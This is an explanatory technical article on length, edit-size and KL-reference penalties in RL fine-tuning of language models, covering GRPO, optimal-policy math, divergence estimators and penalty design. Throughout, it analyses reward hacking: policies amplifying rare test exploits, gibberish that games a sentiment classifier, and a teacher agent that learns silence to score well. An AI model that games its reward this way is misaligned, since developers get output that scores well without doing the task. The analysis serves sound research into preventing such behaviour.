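# Length, edit-size and reference penalties in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

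## What is penalised, and why

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model that can already write produces outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score before the update. The penalty can grow with the length of the output (a length penalty), the amount of existing text or code that the output changes (an edit penalty), or the model's drift from an earlier version of itself (a reference penalty). These quantities are easy to compute, and developers use them as stand-ins for things that are harder to measure, such as whether the extra words were worth reading or whether a colleague can check the patch.

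### From prompt to update

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats until the output y is complete. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is π(y | x), the probability of the whole output. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model viewed as a distribution over outputs, and a rollout is one complete output sampled during training.

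A training step takes some prompts, samples rollouts, gives each rollout a reward, and shifts the model's parameters so that rollouts with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the rest less so. "Expected" has to be a number. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the earlier work, gets it from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, did away with the second network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question GRPO samples a group of rollouts (64 in the original experiments) and scores them against each other. The advantage of rollout i, which sets how strongly the update favours it, is

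Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two rollouts in a group of four are right and earn 1, and the other two are wrong and earn 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The right rollouts therefore get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true however many of the rollouts were wrong.

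GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how much one step can gain by moving a rollout's probability away from its value under the copy of the model that sampled it. That copy is slightly older than the model being trained and is updated throughout training. It is separate from the reference policy, a frozen copy usually from before the reinforcement learning began.

### Where the reward comes from

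For some tasks, a program can check the result, and rewards based on such checks are called verifiable rewards. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses the standard form for mathematics, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. The average reward over many prompts is therefore the model's accuracy. For code, the check is usually a test suite.

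Nobody can write such a program for a good summary or a helpful reply, so developers use a preference reward model instead. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how to train one. People read a Reddit post x with two candidate summaries, y₀ and y₁, and pick the better one. A language model with an added output is then trained on these choices to give each summary y a single score, r(x, y). When the person chose y₁, training pushes σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)) towards 1, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The trained reward model can score summaries that no person has seen. But it imitates human judgement from a limited sample, and that judgement is noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

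*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which training can compute. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. The familiar cases involve preference reward models, but a verifiable reward is also a proxy. For example, rules for scoring mathematics often give some credit for putting the answer in a required format, and a policy can come to focus on earning that credit.

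### One objective

All three penalties fit one formula. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · c(x, y) ]

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own rollouts, r is the task reward, c is the cost, and β is the penalty strength: how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

The choice of β can completely change what the policy learns. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives the usual motivation for a length penalty: under a plain correctness reward, a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same as one of 2,000. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is β times the token count. With β at 0.0001, the short correct answer earns 0.995 and the long one 0.8, so training mildly favours brevity. With β at 0.001, the long correct answer earns −1 and a wrong answer of 50 tokens earns −0.05, so training favours the short wrong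 answer over the long correct one. For these two lengths, the preference switches at a β of about 0.0005. One way to avoid this problem is a correctness-gated penalty, which applies only to rollouts that solved the task.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, even a small penalty can have a large effect. If four correct rollouts have penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the standard deviation is only about 0.011, and the advantages after division are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Penalties ten times as large would give the same advantages. So on problems that the model already solves every time, the penalty provides all of the training signal from the reward, and scaling the penalty down does not weaken that signal. Ackermann and colleagues train with a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, so a small penalty has only a small effect. *DeepSeekMath*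 adds its reference penalty to the training loss, with a weight of 0.04, rather than to the reward, so that penalty is not rescaled either.

### Tokens

The reasons for penalising length are mostly economic. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of chain of thought before they answer. Arora and Zanette note that the computation in a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length, and that the memory for stored intermediate results grows in proportion to it. Shorter outputs reduce cost, waiting time and emissions, and they take less time to read.

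Preference reward models can overvalue length, which is another reason to penalise it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Developers want to remove the part of the output that contributes nothing, but a token count does not distinguish padding from useful work. Arora and Zanette say that a few hundred tokens should be enough for an easy mathematics problem, while a competition problem may need thousands.

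### Edits

An edit penalty compares the output with an original, so it suits tasks like bug repair. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Suppose a loop stops one item early because of the line `for i in range(n - 1):`. Changing it to `for i in range(n):` deletes two code tokens, the minus sign and the 1, so the distance is 2. Changing it to `for i, _ in enumerate(items):` repairs the bug just as well if n is the length of `items`, but the distance is 6.

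The measured size of an edit depends on the unit of counting. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) counts code tokens and divides by the token count of the longer version. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts lines and divides by the number of lines in the buggy program. Counted in lines, the two repairs above are the same size. Zhu and colleagues planted the bugs in their test programs, so they know the smallest repair and can subtract its size from the size of the model's repair. The difference is the excess edit distance. A clearly positive value is a sign of over-editing, meaning the model changed more of the code than the task required.

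Edit-size penalties are meant to produce patches that a person can review. Yang and Jin (2026), in *PAFT*, object to oversized patches because they take more work to review and maintain, even when every test passes. Zhu and colleagues add that small patches preserve undocumented design choices and lower the risk of breaking behaviour that the tests do not cover. In their opening example, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 where a one-line fix was enough, and much of the new code was input checking that no test required. Ke and colleagues also favour small edits because they can speed up generation. When most of the output repeats the input, a decoder can draft tokens by copying them from the prompt and verify several at once.

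Zhu and colleagues checked their measure, excess edit distance, against human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. In 94.8% of the decided cases, the majority found the patch with the lower excess edit distance easier to review. This strongly supports the measure on short functions (the benchmark's average is about ten executable lines) with small planted bugs, though it is imperfect even there. In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with high excess distance, 82.3% of the cases that could be settled contained unnecessary edits, and the others were legitimate alternative fixes.

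### Drift from the reference policy

The reference penalty measures how much more probable an output is under the trained policy π than under the reference policy π₀, regardless of the output's form. For a rollout y from prompt x, the penalty is log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Its average over the trained policy's own rollouts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀.

The divergence is zero only when the policy and the reference policy have identical distributions, and it grows without limit as the policy puts weight on outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The second term is negative, so a single rollout can receive a negative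 penalty. GRPO replaces the plain logarithm with an estimate that has the same average and never falls below zero.

The reference penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, mainly to keep its outputs within the range where the reward is reliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen without it. The researchers trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a classifier trained on product reviews as the reward. Without the penalty, the model continued every passage printed in the paper with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" or a close variant. The classifier's average score for this corresponded to 99.97% positive, but a classifier trained on real reviews is unreliable on such text. Adding a bonus for variety only produced different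 gibberish. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. In this task the researchers relied on it for coherence too, because they asked people to judge only style.

A model can stay close to the reference policy and still behave badly, as the same team discovered by accident. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term, so the model was trained towards negative sentiment while staying near natural language. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned overnight to write only such text, fluently, even when the opening was innocent.

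### How the penalties came into use

The reference penalty is the oldest of the three. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on sequence models and applied it to GPT-2. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* kept the penalty in 2020, and GRPO also used it in 2024. More recently, some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, though omitting it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

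Length penalties for reasoning followed soon after reasoning models. Arora and Zanette date the first open-weight reasoning model to late November 2024. In January 2025, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported using a length penalty in training, and Arora and Zanette published theirs in February. By March, a survey, *Stop Overthinking* (2025), had devoted a section to length rewards, including L1, which trains a model to follow a token budget stated in the prompt.

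Edit penalties first appeared in GRPO in 2026. Ke and colleagues added one in April after seeing edits grow when they rewarded only correctness. They applied it only to bugs that the model was already repairing often enough. Yang and Jin also tried to keep edits small that month, but used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward penalty. In September, Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

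### Three questions for every result

Any result about these penalties has to answer three questions.

- Did the measured quantity (tokens, edit distance, divergence) fall?
- Did task accuracy hold?
- Did the thing that the measure stands for improve?

An improvement in the measured quantity is the least informative result, since the training optimised for it directly. The quantity may still fail to improve if β is too small or the rewards in a group leave the penalty with little effect. Most papers next report task accuracy. The choice of test problems matters here because a model that has learned to stop early may lose no accuracy on easy problems but a good deal on hard ones.

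The last question needs evidence from outside the training objective, such as reviewers' judgements of patches, or a test of whether a shortened chain of thought still states what the answer depended on. Agreement between a measure and human judgement before training is not enough to answer it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* optimised a series of policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker reference penalties. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

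## What a reference penalty can bound

When the penalty is on drift from the reference policy, the objective for a single prompt is E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy. This objective has an exact solution, so we can work out what the penalty permits before training a model. The solution shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not favor good changes over bad ones.

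### The optimal policy

The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each output's new probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one output earns β more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference policy. With a small β, modest differences in reward produce very large differences in probability.

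*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which is a known result in older work on control and inference. For each output, the penalised reward is

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The reward r(y) is the same number as β · log(exp(r(y)/β)). Moving it inside the other logarithm gives

−β · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

By the definition of π*, the denominator is Z · π*(y). Z is the same for every policy, so it separates out as a constant, and averaging over the policy's outputs leaves

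β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

This is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. Maximising the penalised reward is the same task as matching π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. An output with zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. But language models give almost every string at least a tiny probability, so this rules out few outputs.

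### A rare exploit and a rare honest solution

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit on 1% of its attempts at a problem, and the exploit earns 1 more unit of reward than any other response. A policy that always used the exploit would have a divergence from the reference of ln(100), about 4.6 nats (the unit for divergence measured with natural logarithms). With a penalty coefficient of β, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's original odds, 1 to 99, by exp(1/β).

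| β | Exploit's probability at the optimum | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 4.6 nats |

The exploit's rate passes 50% when β falls below about 0.22. Rarity under the reference policy gives limited protection, because the penalty for using an exploit grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. An exploit ten thousand times rarer, which the reference policy uses once in a million attempts, passes 50% at a β of about 0.07, roughly a third of the first threshold.

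Now add an honest solution that the reference policy also finds 1% of the time and that earns the same reward. At β = 0.2, each of the two ends up with a probability of about 38%. For any two outputs a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as under the reference policy. No value of β shifts it toward the honest solution, and a β large enough to keep the exploit rare also keeps the honest solution rare. The penalty helps only if the reference policy already produces honest solutions more often than the exploit. If it produces them 49 times as often, the optimal policy does too.

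A reference penalty can keep every output possible without preserving useful variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that a policy trained this way cannot collapse. But in the exploit example with β = 0.05, all the other outputs together keep a probability of about 0.00002%, which is too small to be useful. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that the optimum itself tends to concentrate its probability when penalties are weak and verifiable rewards are equal, both of which are common in practice. A policy can therefore lose variety even when training optimizes the objective correctly.

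Real training may also fall short of the optimum. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that an update directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the policy samples it. They trained a small model on a single prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive outputs. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The same limit applies to high-reward outputs. A group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of containing an exploit that the policy samples 1% of the time, but almost no chance of containing a one-in-a-million exploit or an equally rare honest solution.

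### What a small divergence guarantees

For a reward between 0 and R, the average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most R · √(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. The same reasoning limits how far the average reward can fall and how much the probability of any event can change. At 0.02 nats, no behaviour can become more than 10 percentage points more common. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change.

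The penalty strength β also caps the optimal policy's divergence from the reference policy. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty never exceeds its gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, its divergence is at most 1/β. For β = 0.2 that cap is 5 nats, well above the point where the inequality stops being informative. Raising β enough to make the inequality informative restricts improvement as much as harm.

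These guarantees also depend on the reference policy being trustworthy. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. The imitator has to give some probability to things people would never do, because its data cannot rule them out, and reinforcement learning can then find and amplify those possibilities. They prove that, for an idealised Bayesian imitator, a policy can earn near-maximal reward with a small total divergence once something unprecedented happens. The bound depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the event, and does not include the amount of training data. Real models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

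Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. A classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because either the agent found a good strategy and the penalty became negligible beside the reward, or the penalty kept the agent from learning anything. So they gave the agent a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token transcript.

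The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many such replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral itself was likely to produce more of them. A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model's over those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and over those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. Longer transcripts with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token but at least as large a share of empty turns, so a low divergence per token is weak reassurance about a long output.

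Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference policy. It gives an action no more probability than any plausible model of the human would, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. This would restore the guarantee, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

In the exploit example, the extra reward was only 1. Rewards from preference models have no fixed maximum, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the models' errors can be extremely large. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The main theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy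 and has a finite mean. Then, for any target reward and any positive divergence limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

The proof moves a little probability onto outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds roughly 10 to the average reward and about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds roughly 10 to the average, but only about 0.0003 nats to the divergence. Using still higher rewards gives the same gain with a divergence as close to zero as desired. If the chance of a reward above t were instead e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, both changes would add about 10 nats.

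Applying the theorem to language models also requires that choosing a token simply appends it to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold for ordinary text generation. If V has light tails, its average can barely change when the divergence is tiny. The resulting policy has a huge score but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing of value, and the theorem does not imply that outputs become much worse.

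The theorem also does not show that training finds such a policy. Under its assumptions, the sum Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, which include the usual 0-or-1 verifiable rewards. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to a reward model with a limited input length either, because such a model can receive only finitely many texts. It is relevant there only if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

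Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. When the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but the evidence suggests that heavy tails are not what makes these models exploitable.

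Light tails are not enough for safety, however. By another theorem in the paper, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if V and X are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. If errors are large only for mediocre outputs, selecting for extreme scores mainly selects large errors, and the true value levels off instead of growing with the score. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value explains why, in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), the true value fell as optimisation against small reward models increased.

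### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that rises much faster for rare outputs. They start from how a proxy reward comes to seem reasonable: it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, is when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy had. If the correlation is ρ, and σ stands for the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy, they prove that

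(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over outputs y sampled from the policy π. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly 49% of the time, exploits the tests 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Honest solutions and exploits both earn a proxy reward of 1, so the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98. A policy that never fails but keeps the 49-to-1 ratio of honest solutions to exploits has a χ² of 1, and the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.8 standard deviations. A policy that always exploits earns the same proxy reward, but its χ² is 99 and the bound is negative. The guarantee depends on honest solutions being common. If the two percentages were swapped, the correlation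 would be only 0.1, and the proxy would hardly be reasonable even before optimization.

Laidlaw and colleagues base their case against KL on how KL and χ² treat the log-ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)). As the log-ratio grows, the KL penalty on an output increases linearly and the χ² penalty exponentially. If the reference policy produces an exploit 1% of the time, a policy that always uses it has a KL of 4.6 nats and a χ² of 99. For a one-in-a-million exploit, the figures are 13.8 nats and about a million. The χ² penalty grows fast enough to rule out the heavy-tailed construction above, at least when the reward has a finite variance. The earlier move with a KL of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000.

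The theorem also gives a penalty strength, σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²), which multiplies the square root of χ². The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty needs to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and restates the rule. But ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which developers cannot compute.

In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the median true reward from 16.37, the reference policy's score, to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this collapse, with medians of 16.81 for the best KL penalty and 16.94 for the best χ² penalty. The difference between them is smaller than the spread across the KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27 over five seeds), so the practical advantage of χ² for chatbots is unproven, though its results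 varied less.

Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences in simulated tasks with many steps, where it matters what the penalty compares. Small changes in individual actions can add up to a very different course of events. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies trained with a penalty on changes in the distribution of actions did no better than the reference policy, while those trained with a penalty on changes in the distribution of states and actions they reached did clearly better. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that writes one reply, but they can differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

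### Estimating the divergence from samples

All of this assumes that training optimises the stated objective, and common implementations do not. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the KL divergence from the sampled rollouts, usually token by token. With w = π₀/π for the sampled token, the common estimators are

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½ (log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the plain log-ratio, and GRPO uses K3 instead. Both are correct on average, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. K2 is wrong on average, but the error is small when the two policies are similar.

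Training needs the gradient of the divergence, or how it changes with the policy's parameters, and a correct estimate of the divergence does not ensure a correct gradient. When the parameters change, the average estimate can change both because each rollout's estimate changes and because the policy produces a different mix of rollouts. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, the update accounts only for the change in the mix, while if they add it to the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in each rollout's estimate.

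The changes in each rollout's K1 estimate cancel out on average because probabilities always sum to 1. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, but putting it in the loss gives only noise that averages to zero. When Tang and Munos (2025) tried the loss version on a small problem in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, the divergence it was meant to reduce grew over time.

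Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy. Suppose, as before, that the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. K1 is about 0.59 for the common answer and −1.61 for the rare one, so subtracting it from the reward favours the rare answer and pulls the policy back towards the reference. K3 is about 0.14 for the common answer and 2.39 for the rare one, so subtracting it makes the rare answer even rarer.

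GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which pulls the policy back, but Tang and Munos show that it follows the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the intended divergence with the two policies reversed. In the two-answer case, the reversed divergence pulls about as hard as the intended one when the policy is at 60% and 40%, and more than ten times as hard at 99% and 1%. It also has a different optimum, β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the 1% exploit, this formula gives a probability of 10% at β = 1, 80% at β = 0.2 and 95% at β = 0.05. The intended penalty gives 2.7%, 60% and nearly 100% at the same values of β. The reversed penalty is therefore worse at keeping the exploit rare, but it leaves more probability on the alternatives when β is small.

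Those figures treat the output as a single choice. When an output has many tokens, a token-by-token loss also leaves out how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. Tang and Munos conclude that K3 in the loss then does not match any standard divergence between whole outputs.

Several methods can correct the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that K2 in the loss has the correct gradient for each token, even though its average is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found K2 the most stable choice in tests on diffusion language models, which do not generate strictly from left to right. With K1 in the loss, those models drifted without restraint. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell reduce the noise by calculating the divergence over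 all possible next tokens at each step, and derive an unbiased gradient for it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss was unstable in many runs. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably and did better with a smaller β. Of these two, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

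Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. Some of it could instead come from penalty strength, since K3 in the loss pulls harder on a policy that has drifted far, and weaker penalties did better throughout. The penalty was more useful when the rollouts came from an out-of-date copy of the policy, as they do in many large training runs. With such rollouts, both stable arrangements prevented instabilities that appeared without a penalty. Because the estimator and its position change the penalty's effect so much, the same β in two papers may constrain the models quite differently.

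## How length penalties enter the reward

A length penalty acts from the first update, whereas a reference penalty starts at zero because the policy and the reference policy are identical at the start of training. How much a length penalty reduces accuracy depends on which rollouts it applies to, what it compares their lengths with, and how the training algorithm then processes the reward.

### A flat cost per token

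The simplest form subtracts the same amount for every token, whether or not the answer is right:

r = 1{correct} − β · L

Here 1{correct} is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of tokens. On a given prompt, the average reward is the solve rate minus β times the average length. Suppose a change in the policy saves ΔL tokens on average and lowers the solve rate by Δp. The average reward rises if

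β · ΔL > Δp

Shortening responses raises the average reward whenever the number of tokens saved, times the penalty strength, exceeds the accuracy lost. At β = 0.0001, saving 1,000 tokens adds 0.1 to the reward, so training favours any change that saves 1,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

The penalty per token is the same for every prompt, so the reward can favour guessing over a full attempt on hard prompts. Suppose a full attempt takes 4,000 tokens, and a one-line guess takes almost none but is never right. Guessing avoids a penalty of 0.4, so it gets a higher average reward on every prompt that the model solves less than 40% of the time. On a problem with a 10% solve rate, the average reward is −0.3 for full attempts and about 0 for guesses. The model may never learn this strategy in training, and it can't apply it selectively if it can't tell hard prompts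 from easy ones.

### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette's penalty is correctness-gated, and it measures length relative to the other correct answers to the same prompt. Arora and Zanette use the reward

r = 1{correct} · (1 − β · σ((L − m)/s))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is the logistic function. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, a correct answer always earns more than 1 − β. With β below 1, even an extremely long correct answer beats a wrong one, and a short guess gains nothing unless it is right.

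The break-even rule is now proportional, because the average reward is the solve rate times the average reward of a correct answer, which lies between 1 − β and 1. Shortening answers therefore cannot make up for losing more than a fraction β of the correct ones. At β = 0.2, for example, a fall in the solve rate from 50% to below 40% always lowers the average reward.

That limit assumes fixed values of m and s, but training recomputes them from the current rollouts. If every correct answer became half as long, each would receive the same reward as before, and the next update would again favour the shorter ones. The penalty has no target length, so small losses of accuracy can add up over many updates.

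Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward still solves every problem. They assume that each prompt has a correct output and that the policy can choose its output for each prompt separately, so the best choice is a short correct output. But a real model has to work out the answer as it writes, and cutting the work short can make the answer wrong. The proof shows that a wrong answer never earns more reward than a right one, but it is little help in predicting how accurate a trained model will be.

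### What division by the standard deviation does

When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β, as in the earlier example. The result is very different if the longest rollout is wrong, because one low reward then accounts for most of the standard deviation. Under the flat penalty with β = 0.0001, four rollouts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get these advantages:

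| Rollout | All four correct | 400-token rollout wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +1.34 | +0.60 |
| 200 tokens | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 300 tokens | −0.45 | +0.55 |
| 400 tokens | −1.34 | −1.73 |

The gap between the 100-token and 300-token answers is 1.79 in the first group and about 0.05 in the second, roughly a fortieth as large. β also matters again in the second group, where a tenfold increase in β widens the gap about eightfold.

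The penalty therefore acts most on easy prompts, where groups are often entirely correct. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer, compared with only 0.4% at a solve rate of 50%. The pressure to shorten stays at full strength until some rollouts fail, and then the failures dominate the advantages. Developers partly want this, since most of the padding is on easy prompts.

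Under the flat penalty, the same cancellation happens when every rollout is wrong. At a solve rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups the update strongly favours the shortest rollout. A correctness-gated penalty gives every rollout in such a group the same reward, so the group produces no update.

Arora and Zanette tested the effect of dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. They calculated that if all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − β and 1, the shortest answer's normalised advantage is √3, or about 1.73, for any β. When they trained with normalised advantages, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own method subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and does not divide.

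Even without a length penalty, dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts training by giving extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). In a group of eight with one wrong answer, it multiplies every advantage by about 3, compared with 2 in an evenly split group. In the all-correct group in the table, the multiplier is about 89. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends dropping the division if the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.

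### Weighing length by the solve rate

The Adaptive Length Penalty, or ALP, makes tokens cheaper on hard prompts. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, estimate difficulty from the rollouts that training samples anyway. As Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) write it in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the reward is

r = 1{correct} − β · L · max(p, 1/G)

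where p is the share of correct answers in the group and G is the group's size. Wrong answers incur the charge too, but it is small if the model rarely solves the prompt.

Abandoning a prompt now saves β · p · L in penalty and loses p in expected reward, so p cancels and guessing raises the net reward only if β · L is greater than 1. With β at 0.0001 and attempts of 4,000 tokens, β · L is 0.4, so guessing does not help at any solve rate of at least 1/G. Under the flat penalty, it helped at any solve rate below 40%.

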